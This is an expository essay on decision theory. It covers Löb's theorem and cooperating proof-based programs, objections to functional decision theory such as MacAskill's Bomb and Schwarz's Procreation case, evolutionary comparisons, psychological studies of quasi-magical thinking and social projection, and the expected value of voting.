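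When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. They still cooperate, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Here A stands for "the first program cooperates", B for "the second program cooperates", and □P for "P has a proof in ordinary arithmetic".

1. By design, A holds exactly when □B does, and B holds exactly when □A does.
2. Suppose that there were a proof of "A and B". It would give a proof of A and a proof of B, so both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate. Therefore, if □(A and B), then A and B.
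3. Step 2 uses only facts about the two programs and about proofs, so it is itself provable in arithmetic.
4. Löb's theorem states that if "if □P, then P" is provable, P is provable too. So "A and B" is provable.
5. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

Step 4 is surprising because Löb showed that "If P has a proof, then P" is provable only when P itself is provable, even though it looks like a truism that should be provable for every P. The two programs may have different programmers and different code, as long as each can verify how the other works. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

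FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn another $1,000 at the stakes of the twin dilemma. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which has a second condition for cooperating. It must also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program that always cooperates, which earns it the extra $1,000, and still cooperates with FairBot.

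These results show that agents who can see how each other reasons can cooperate reliably without being copies or trusting each other. The results do not favour FDT over CDT, because a causal decision theorist who had to submit a program would also submit FairBot, knowing that the opponent will read it and respond. FairBot also never compares one act with another, so it never has to evaluate what would happen if it did something else.

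A program that does weigh its acts by searching for proofs can go badly wrong, again because of Löb's theorem. Suppose a program is offered either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10", and takes the act with the highest proved payoff. Here an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose also that if the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" has a proof, the program finds it before any other useful proof. The program would then take the $5, which would make the statement true, since the program never takes the $10. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

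Researchers call such conditionals spurious counterfactuals. A common fix makes the program "play chicken", meaning that if it proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as arithmetic is consistent, the program can never find such a proof, so it cannot rule out an action before choosing.

The patch fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if and only if the program crosses it because the program's arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the program could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only by playing chicken, which requires a proof that it would not cross. Crossing after such a proof would mean that its arithmetic was inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and the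 program refuses to cross a safe bridge.

### The argument that there is nothing to find

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (26 October 2026), Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, argues that the conditionals FDT needs do not exist. She addresses the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, not TDT, UDT or versions that use conditional probabilities. Her argument uses a mathematical theory strong enough to reason about computer programs. If a program halts with a certain output, the theory can prove this by following the program step by step. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program behaves differently, for example that it returns 1 on an input where it returns 0. The theory can refute any such supposition, so adding it produces a contradiction.

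From this, jessicata draws a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker is that the problem is difficult and philosophical, so Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to call it merely technical. The stronger is that it is "not a well-posed problem". On this view, there are no facts about these conditionals for an account to get right, so FDT is ill-defined.

The weaker conclusion seems correct. Each repair involves a choice about what the supposition should mean, and none is routine mathematics. The contradiction alone does not establish the stronger conclusion, because an agent can reason from a false supposition without drawing every consequence, as Kocurek's approach allows. An argument that all the ways of limiting the consequences are equally arbitrary would establish it, and the five readings of one false sum give some reason to think they are.

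An earlier critique, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), suggests possible replacements for them. It imagines a robot that reads its own source code, "A", and then does X. Later, the robot wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Code A always leads to X, so a robot that did Y would have had different code, perhaps "B", and would have read "B" instead. This story is consistent, but it requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

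One reader thought this would lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left pays better. To consider going right, it must imagine a world that produced a robot that goes right despite that experience. Such a world might differ from ours in many other ways, and might happen to be very rich. The robot could then go right because the rich world looks attractive, even though going right would not make its own world rich. The reply was that a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option is even stranger to imagine. Even if so, the example shows that avoiding contradictions does not by itself produce good advice. The post's author also expected the approach to have much in common with EDT, since both treat an act as a sign of what sort of agent one is.

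*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a story that appeared a month after the 2026 post, defends the ordinary practice of planning. A customer sues a delivery robot that promised the fastest route and took an hour. The customer simulates a different launch and shows that the pizza would have arrived in 15 minutes. The robot objects that an accurate simulation must include the robot itself, whose program never chooses that launch, so no accurate simulation could show it. The judge sides with the customer. The robots can't plan with a simulation that includes themselves anyway, because it shows them only a simulated robot starting another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

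The customer's simulation leaves out the robot's program and lets the launch be set freely. This shows that a deterministic agent can sensibly ask what would happen if it did something else, but it helps CDT more than FDT. When a predictor has studied the robot's program, a planner who leaves the program out has to decide whether the prediction changes along with the launch. A planner who holds the prediction fixed is reasoning causally, while one who lets it change has added one of the arrows that FDT needs, which the simulation did not supply. The story ends with the customer wondering whether a simulation of the whole station could ever be useful for planning.

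### What would settle the question

A functional theorist could answer most of these objections with a procedure for drawing the graph that doesn't depend on knowing the desired answer. The procedure would have to specify, from a description of a predictor, how far the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning. A good test would be an unfamiliar case, such as an interviewer who relies partly on a candidate's record and partly on a hunch. If people who disagreed about Newcomb's problem applied the procedure separately and got the same graph, that would be strong evidence against jessicata's claim that there is nothing to find. To meet MacAskill's concern, the procedure should also give the same result when someone rewrites the agent's program in another language.

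A critic could settle the matter the other way by proving that no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as keeping probabilities coherent, ignoring differences of notation and giving the same output to distant twins. If only the condition about twins caused the conflict, functional theorists could keep the contingent supposition that Kocurek describes. They would then have a well-defined theory for predictors who have examined the agent, but would have to give up the claim that she also determines what an independent stranger on the other side of the universe will do.

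## Which theory leaves its followers better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the ground that functional agents "achieve more utility" than causal or evidential ones. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a similar claim about agents who live among accurate predictors. On 29 June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked the claim in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay argues that, because of the trouble with counterpossibles, FDT gives no definite advice and so cannot make anyone better off. It also argues that people who took the advice usually credited to FDT would not be better off in any sense that defenders of rival theories have to accept.

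### Three ways of keeping score

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collected Yudkowsky and Soares's statements about utility and found that they use several measures. Sometimes they average over all the situations an agent might have faced, given her policy, and sometimes they seem to mean what she gets over her lifetime. Schwarz describes the lifetime measure as the one an engineer would use to design an agent from scratch. Critics of FDT often look instead at the agent's payoff in her actual situation.

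Once an agent has seen something that depended on a prediction, the choice with the best payoff in her actual situation can differ from the choice with the best average payoff. The table gives two cases from earlier sections and a third, explained below, in which she can see a bomb.

| Case | Better in her actual situation | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two full transparent boxes | Taking both, by $1,000 | Taking one, by $979,010 |
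| Blackmail letter, 0.09% error | Paying, by $999,000 | Refusing, by $100 |
| Visible bomb, life worth $10 million | Paying $100 to avoid it, by $9,999,900 | Taking the bomb, by almost $100 |

CDT gives the better answer in every row of the middle column, and FDT does in every row of the last column. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish causal agents generally do better on that test. He grants that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, and that he cannot prove his own test is the right one.

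Demski told MacAskill that the relevant average uses the probabilities at the start of a problem. MacAskill thought this would lead to absurd advice. Suppose a woman expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier beliefs, she should still choose avocado. Demski replied that a policy can respond to what she learns, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" had the highest expected value from the start. Judging policies by the average gives different advice from ordinary updating only when what she would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

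Bentham's Bulldog claims that EDT wins on average in the smoking lesion problem, because evidential agents smoke less and so tend to be healthier. That follows only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. Suppose half the followers of every theory have the lesion. With the earlier figures, the chance of survival is then worth $500,000 on average in every group, and the groups that smoke get another $1,000 from smoking, so they do better than evidential agents.

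An agent's lifetime payoff depends on the world she will live in. Schwarz points out that an engineer should not build an FDT agent if someone is waiting to punish FDT agents. Suppose the agent will face the transparent boxes once, where FDT earns her $979,010 more than CDT on average. Suppose also that, with probability h, she will meet someone who fines FDT agents $10 million. The engineer should then choose FDT over CDT only if h is below about 9.8%.

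### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill designed a case in which following the policy that is better on average can kill the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if she was expected to take Right. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. A note says that the predictor expected her to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

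CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left. To see why, suppose that the prediction concerned what she would do on seeing a bomb, and that if she found Left empty she would take it. Let L be the value of her life in dollars. The average costs of the two policies are:

- Take Left despite the bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × L
- Take Right on seeing the bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

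Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent's life is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. If she values it at $10 million, the risk costs her an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Out of a trillion trillion people with this policy, about one burns to death and each of the others saves $100. At the same $10 million value, FDT's advice would change to taking Right if the predictor's error rate were above about one in 100,000.

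MacAskill argues that FDT's advice violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent can see the bomb and knows what each box would do to her, so she has no need to average over possible outcomes. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

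### Is the case too unlikely to matter?

Demski compares someone who complains about finding the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* likened MacAskill's objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that then crashed. But the agent who finds the bomb can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler cannot withdraw his bet after losing and the passengers cannot get off the plane. The comparisons hold only if the agent should keep acting on the earlier odds, which MacAskill denies.

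*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, makes a better version of the point. When a predictor responds to what someone would do, the two are in effect playing a game. A good strategy can look irrational in a branch that play hardly ever reaches, as in the old debate over whether to pay a blackmailer. Bentham's Bulldog first wrote that only one academic decision theorist accepts FDT, meaning Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Bentham's Bulldog later corrected the number to zero. The reply's writer, "just barely" a published decision theorist, asks to be counted as accepting FDT.

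One reader suspected that Bomb relies on our difficulty with tiny probabilities. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they accept larger risks every day. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the rate is 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and one of taking Right costs $99. Under FDT, someone who can see the fine should then pay $1,000 rather than $100. This is much less shocking, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way, so the objection does not depend on the horror or the extreme odds.

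Bentham's Bulldog gives another case in which the bad outcome is common. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes the agent only if he predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Let W be the value of waking and C the harm of losing the leg. A policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − C), and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. FDT therefore recommends cutting unless losing the leg would be almost as bad as never waking. Nearly everyone with that policy wakes up and eventually has to carry it out, so a defender of FDT cannot dismiss the outcome as rare.

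But the agent can also say that without the policy, she would almost certainly still be asleep. She is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that she pays thirty years after her rescue. By contrast, the person who burns gets nothing from her policy. She would have been better off as someone who takes Right, even though the predictor would then have put a bomb in Left.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

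Some defenders say the agent facing the bomb cannot tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real person $100.

MacAskill's description leaves open what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, so the predictor should put no bomb there. If the real agent nonetheless finds a bomb in Left, the predictor has made a mistake, and her response to the bomb played no part in the prediction. Even updateless theories then tell her to take Right, as a reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out.

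If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real one has some reason to wonder whether she is the simulation, but how much depends on what she expects to do. Suppose that she cares about the real person's fate and reasons causally. If she expects to take Left, she should be nearly certain that she is simulated, because someone who would take Left almost never sees a bomb outside the simulation. She will therefore think Left is safe. If she expects to take Right, she should give each possibility about 50%, because someone who would take Right sees a bomb both in the simulation and outside it. She will then think Left carries an even chance of burning to death, and will pay the $100 to avoid it. So the doubt about being a simulation does not by itself lead her to FDT's answer.

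It also helps only if she cares about the real person. The same reader observed that a selfish agent would reason that she should take Right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is about to vanish with the simulation and a terrible difference if she is real. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Bentham's Bulldog raises the same difficulty and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the agent knows she is real. This addition is weaker, because if an agent could use her consciousness to tell the two situations apart, she might choose differently in them, and the simulation would no longer predict her behaviour well.

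Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids the issue by removing the simulation. In his version, the predictor knows what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and the alternative to burning is a box of glitter that takes hours to clean up. FDT still recommends the bomb. Schmied accepts this and imagines the agent weeping, pacing for an hour and then taking the bomb out of loyalty to her past self. He leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone could go through with it.

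### Does paying the driver break the same principle?

When Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, she knows that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should therefore keep the money. Several defenders of functional decision theory pointed this out to MacAskill. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject the principle as stated.

The MIRI employee offered another counterexample, in which a predictor proposes a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she does not. She can back out after losing, but the predictor will pay her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid her losses. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs always backs out, so she never wins anything. Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, she hears about the bet before the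 toss, which makes it harder to say that she has no reason to care about the side she bet on.

These examples are stronger evidence against Guaranteed Payoffs than for taking the bomb. Gauthier's test allows an agent to act on an intention only if she does not expect to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. The hitchhiker and the woman who loses her leg pass this test, but the agent facing the bomb and the person who loses the coin bet fail it. Someone could therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs and pay the driver, but still refuse to take the bomb. To defend taking it, a functional theorist has to argue that an agent has reason to act for the benefit of people she might have been but is not.

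### Schwarz's Procreation case

Schwarz describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly even by the lifetime measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If staying childless were the right choice under FDT, his father would probably have stayed childless too, and the man would not exist. So under FDT, he should have the child.

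Suppose that a happy childless life is worth 100, a miserable life 60, and not existing 0. Let r be the probability that his father did whatever FDT recommends, and suppose that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. Having a child is then worth 60 to him and staying childless is worth (1 − r) × 100, so FDT recommends having the child if r is above 40%. A son who followed CDT in the same position would stay childless and get 100.

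An engineer who designed the son today would also want him to stay childless, since the father has already made his choice and nobody predicted what the son would do. FDT gives different advice because it evaluates the son's options by varying the output of a function that his father also used. So FDT does not always recommend the behaviour that would give a newly designed agent the best life, because its advice also takes into account what other agents who follow FDT would have done.

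Heighn, in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3 contra omnizoid contra me*, replied that Procreation is unfair to FDT. The objection has some merit, because a causal son benefits from having a functional father without making the same sacrifice himself, and if theories ran in families, causal fathers would have no sons at all. But that advantage is in how many people exist, not in how well they live. The objection also threatens the twin prisoner's dilemma, which functional theorists rely on. In both cases, the agent's fortune depends on how someone else applied the same function, so if that makes Procreation unfair, it is hard to see why the twin prisoner's dilemma is fair.

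### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in that dilemma. They acknowledge an obstacle to making this definition precise. A game could punish anyone who acts as a copy of the agent would. It seems fair, since its rules mention only behaviour, but the agent can never win because her copy would do whatever she does.

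Schwarz sees a further problem in the words "depends on". If they refer to evidence, EDT will often come out ahead. If they refer to causes, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. FDT wins only if the words are read in a way that suits FDT. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint and invents a game in which two-boxers end up richer, because a predictor gives $1 million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

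*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply on LessWrong, calls this game Newcomb's Revenge. In its version, the agent can also take or leave a sure $1,000. It argues that FDT loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent into believing that she is in an ordinary Newcomb problem. An agent who knew that her simulated choice would decide the payment in Revenge would take both boxes in the simulation and collect $1,001,000. But if predictors may deceive people, there is also a mirror-image game, Newcomb's Apology, which rewards people who would take one box.

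| Game | Functional agent gets | Causal agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge, with deception | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology, with deception | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out and the comparison depends on Newcomb's problem. The reply applies the same reasoning to games that reward or punish a theory by name. This is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the world. But an engineer choosing a design cares how common each game actually is, and two symmetrical games may not be equally common.

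A reader of the reply asked how the simulated agent could know about Revenge without also learning that she was probably simulated, which would make her useless for predicting ordinary behaviour. The reply's author answered with a game with stakes of $1 and $1,000 and a version of Revenge with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. If an agent thinks she may be in either, she should take both boxes even in the small game, because the billion matters more. FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent thinks she might be in. This defends the theory's consistency but makes its advice harder to state.

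Demski prefers to define the class of problems with a game tree. The tree shows every point at which the agent might have to choose, and groups together the points she cannot tell apart. A simulation of her counts as another of her own moves. Payoffs depend only on her moves and on chance, so no agent can be penalized for holding a particular theory. UDT recommends the plan that is best as judged from the start of the tree. A causal theorist also requires each part of the plan to still be best when play reaches it. The game tree defines fairness exactly, and under that definition an updateless agent is sure to have the highest average payoff. But both results depend on treating the prediction as one of the agent's own moves, which a causal theorist has no reason to accept.

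### Guards and inmates

An argument about whether FDT endorses itself does not depend on what counts as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares fault CDT for recommending its own replacement, and *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a problem in which FDT seems to do the same. Someone copies a deterministic agent and makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its role, and they play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position.

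| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula, an agent varies her function's output only for the observations she has actually made. The guard therefore varies only the output for "guard", while the inmate's act comes from the output for "inmate". Because a function can return different acts for different inputs, the guard treats the inmate's act as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects. They get 0 and −1, an average of −0.5, when cooperating would have given them 4 and 3, an average of 3.5. Before learning her role, the agent would therefore want to follow a different theory.

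A single deeper computation that produces both outputs would not link them again, because the formula sets one output directly and cuts every arrow leading into it.

A reader pointed out that the version of FDT that selects policies, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, avoids this result. There, the agent compares four plans. Cooperating in both roles is worth 3.5 on average, defecting in both is worth −0.5, and each of the two mixed plans is worth 0.5. She chooses to cooperate in both roles and has no reason to want a different theory. The post's author agreed and added a correction. The argument therefore succeeds against the published formula but not against the policy-selecting version. The choice between the two versions matters because the simpler one fails a test that Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT.

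### Functional agents in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared decision theories by having agents that follow them compete in an evolving population. In such models, agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, so the results depend heavily on which agents meet and what they can tell about each other.

In the twin dilemma, let f be the share of functional agents, and let everyone else be causal. If agents can recognise each other's theories, functional agents cooperate among themselves and defect against causal agents. They average f × $1,000,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000, while causal agents always get $1,000. Functional agents then spread no matter how rare they are at first.

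If agents in Dai's mixed population cannot recognise one another, functional agents who cooperate average f × $1,000,000 and causal agents average $1,000 more. Over many generations, causal agents spread until functional agents make up only about 0.1% of the population. Cooperating is then worth no more to functional agents than the $1,000 they would each get by defecting, so they defect as well, and neither group has an advantage.

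Cooperation can also survive when agents can't recognise their own kind, if they tend to meet them anyway, as when relatives live close together. If an agent meets one of her own kind with probability a and otherwise meets someone at random, functional agents who cooperate are ahead whenever a × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means a above 0.1%. The threshold is so low because an agent in the twin dilemma gives up only $1,000 by cooperating. With the prison sentences in Schwarz's version, a small group of cooperators would be ahead only if a were above five ninths, or about 56%. Either theory can therefore come out ahead in a simulation, depending on the payoffs and meeting rules its designer picks.

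Evolution also selects for average success. If a mistaken blackmailer ruins one functional agent, this hardly affects the growth of her group, so the success of functional agents in a simulation would not answer a causal theorist who thinks that she should have paid. Such a result could still help Schwarz's engineer, who would build causal agents who care about others. These agents also cooperate with their twins, but in a population where nobody can recognise anyone, they would go on cooperating however rare they became, and selfish agents would gradually replace them. Functional agents would stop cooperating as they became rarer, early enough to survive.

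## How alike must two agents be for one choice to count as both?

The players in the twin dilemma are copies of each other, but two real people, or two different computer programs, are usually alike only in some ways. How similar the other player must be before an agent should cooperate depends on the payoffs and on which kind of similarity matters in her decision theory.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 points each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets nothing. An evidential agent asks how likely the other player is to choose as she does. If that probability is q whichever way she chooses, her expected payoffs are:

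- Cooperate: 3q
- Defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

She should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

A functional agent instead uses s, the probability that the other player runs her decision function on the same inputs. If he doesn't, his choice doesn't depend on hers. Suppose such players cooperate half the time. Against them, she averages 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

- Cooperate: 3s + 1.5(1 − s)
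- Defect: s + 3(1 − s)

She should cooperate if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. In this case the two thresholds describe the same situation, although this one looks less demanding. When s is 3/7, the players match for certain in 3/7 of cases and by luck in half of the other 4/7, for a total of 5/7. The functional threshold also depends on how often unrelated players cooperate. It is 1/3 if they never do and 1/2 if they always do.

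The two questions have different answers when something other than shared reasoning makes choices match, as in MacAskill's case of a predictor who looks only at nationality. If two players share only a habit from their upbringing, an evidential agent who has not yet noticed her own inclination should cooperate as long as the habit makes their choices match often enough. A functional agent defects, because the players share no reasoning and s is therefore zero.

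Higher stakes for cooperation lower both thresholds. In the twin dilemma, a 50.05% chance of a match is enough to favor cooperating. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper uses payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, which put the threshold at 75%. With an 80% chance of a match, the expected payoff is 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting.

In Topper's simulations, the players also have to recognise each other. Each agent receives a signal of the other's type (functional, always cooperating or always defecting) that is correct with probability p. A functional agent who sees the signal for "functional" gains from cooperating only if the other player is functional and has also read her correctly. If he has misread her, his function has received a different input and returns "defect". If the agents that always cooperate have died out and the other two types are equally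 common, a player who appears functional is functional with probability 2p/(1 + p). Cooperating is then the better choice if that probability multiplied by p exceeds 1/2, which requires p to be above about 64%. In the simulations, functional agents never cooperated when p was 60% or less, and began to take over at around 65%.

### Hofstadter's twenty correspondents

Hofstadter argues for superrationality without mentioning probabilities. All the players face the same problem with the same information. If the problem has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they will all choose alike. Either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers the first outcome, so the rational answer must be to cooperate.

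A causal theorist can accept every step of the argument except the last, which is that a player may choose as if picking the answer for everyone. The symmetry of the problem implies only that rational players' answers will match, and the causal theorist thinks they will all defect. The argument also applies only among players who are superrational and know that the others are.

In his *Scientific American* column of June 1983, Hofstadter described putting the problem to twenty friends and acquaintances, many of them academics. Each sent him a single choice, which he played against the choices of the other nineteen, using the payoffs above in dollars. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected.

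So clever people with time to think did not converge on one answer. The experiment cannot show how far any of their choices depended on a shared way of reasoning, since the six who cooperated might have had six different reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the six, explained that he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it. That is a preference about what sort of person to be, and it would be just as good a reason to cooperate if nobody else reasoned as he did.

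### Cooperating until one knows

Psychologists have looked for signs that people treat their own choice as evidence about someone else's. In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 80 Princeton students play a series of games for money. Several were one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. Each dilemma appeared in three forms, scattered through the series. In one, the student did not know the opponent's move. In another, the student learned before choosing that the opponent had cooperated, and in the third, that the opponent had defected.

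Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the opponent's move. Kindness or fairness would not explain this, since a kind or fair player has more reason to cooperate with someone known to have cooperated. In about a quarter of the sets of three games, one for each condition, a student defected in both games where the opponent's move was known and cooperated in the one where it was not.

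An evidential agent might do that, because her choice is no longer evidence about a move she has already seen. So might a functional agent. Her opponent did not know her move, so what her function returns after she has seen his move does not affect him. Shafir and Tversky proposed something weaker, quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence an outcome that is already settled, although they would deny believing it. In a related test, 40 students faced a real version of Newcomb's problem, with $20 in one box and possibly $250 in the other. A computer program, described as 85% accurate, had supposedly predicted their choices from their earlier play. Of the students, 65% took one box.

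Later experiments by Rachel Croson (1999), Shu Li and John Taplin (2002), and Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) compared known and unknown moves. They found a similar pattern, but its size varied widely.

| Rate of cooperation | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
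| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Learning that the opponent had cooperated reduced cooperation by 21 percentage points in the original study but by 2 in Croson's. Some people seem to reason differently when they don't yet know the other player's choice. None of these experiments measured whether the opponent's choice depended on the player's reasoning, and a player who acts as if it did may be mistaken.

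### Seeing oneself in others

People also tend to expect others to behave as they do, a tendency psychologists call social projection. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977) asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed thought 62% of their peers would agree too, while those who refused thought only 33% would. Brian Mullen and colleagues (1985) combined 115 tests of this effect and found it reliable.

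The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that some of the projection Ross and colleagues called a false consensus is reasonable, because one's own choice is a sample of one. Suppose a player initially considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, she should expect 2/3 of others to cooperate if she cooperates, and 1/3 if she defects. Her choice then matches a stranger's with a probability of 2/3, just short of the 5/7 above which cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. So even an evidential agent who knows nothing else about people should defect at those payoffs.

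Her choice is weaker evidence about others the more she already knows about them. If she has already seen ten people choose, her own choice changes her forecast by only 1/13, or about 8 percentage points. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people still give their own response extra weight after they receive information about others, so projection tends to make people feel more representative than their evidence warrants. Even well-calibrated projection is only knowledge of a correlation, like that between two people with the same upbringing, so a functional agent cannot get a value for s from it.

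### Ten thousand votes at once

In everyday life, people most often say that their choice stands for many when they talk about voting. George Quattrone and Tversky studied this belief in *Causal versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984). They asked 315 Stanford students to imagine supporting Party A in an election in a fictional country, where each party had four million supporters and another four million voters supported neither. Some students read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, while others read that it would depend on the unaligned voters.

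A single vote has the same effect in both stories, but only in the first is one supporter's decision to vote a sign that the party will win. Students who read the first story were more likely to associate their own voting with a victory for their party. Only 7% of them said they would not vote, compared with 16% of those who read the second. Acevedo and Krueger (2004) also found that students expected other supporters of their side to make the same choice they did about whether to vote. Many also believed that their vote mattered regardless of what it indicated about other people.

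These students treated a sign of victory as a reason to vote, as EDT recommends. The studies do not show that anyone else's turnout depends on one student's reasoning. Supporters of a party may turn out together because of good weather, a close race or an effective campaign.

Some dependence might still exist. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional agents "form successful voting coalitions in elections". Suppose that 10,000 supporters of a candidate share a decision function, so either all of them vote or none do. Suppose that, without them, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere within a million votes either way. They change the result if their candidate would otherwise lose by fewer than 10,000 votes. The chance of that is 10,000 in 2,000,000, or 0.5%, compared with one in two million for a single vote.

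If a win is worth $1,000 to a selfish voter and voting costs her $2 in time, her vote alone is worth a twentieth of a cent to her, and she should stay at home. If she treats her choice as deciding all 10,000 votes, they are worth $5 to her, and she votes. She counts only her own $2 because she does not care what voting costs the other 9,999.

Few people vote for selfish reasons, though, and an altruist has to count everybody's costs. Suppose a win is worth $100 million to the country as a whole.

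| | One vote | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of deciding the election** | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| **Expected benefit to everyone** | $50 | $500,000 |
| **Cost to those who vote** | $2 | $20,000 |

The benefit is 25 times the cost in both columns. An altruist who reasons causally already has good reason to vote, and treating her choice as the choice of 10,000 people doesn't strengthen that reason. If voting were not worthwhile for one altruist, it would not be worthwhile for the whole group either.

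The columns agree because the margin was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. If polls showed for certain that her candidate was 5,000 to 15,000 votes behind, with every margin in between equally likely, one more vote could not change the result, but the group's votes would change it half the time. An altruist would then vote under FDT but not under CDT. Most voters do not know the margin that precisely, however, and an altruist in their position would make almost the same choices under either theory.

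The example also assumes that everyone who shares her reasoning supports her candidate. But people on both sides ask whether voting is worthwhile, and they may answer in the same way. If 8,000 of the other candidate's supporters share her decision function too, the group adds only 2,000 votes to her side and decides the election 0.1% of the time. The selfish voter's expected gain falls to $1, so she stays at home. Voting now costs the altruist's group $36,000 for an expected benefit of $100,000, a much worse return than her single vote seemed to offer. Nobody knows how many people on either side share a given voter's reasoning. If the number is tiny, as Dai suspects, the selfish voter has no reason to vote.

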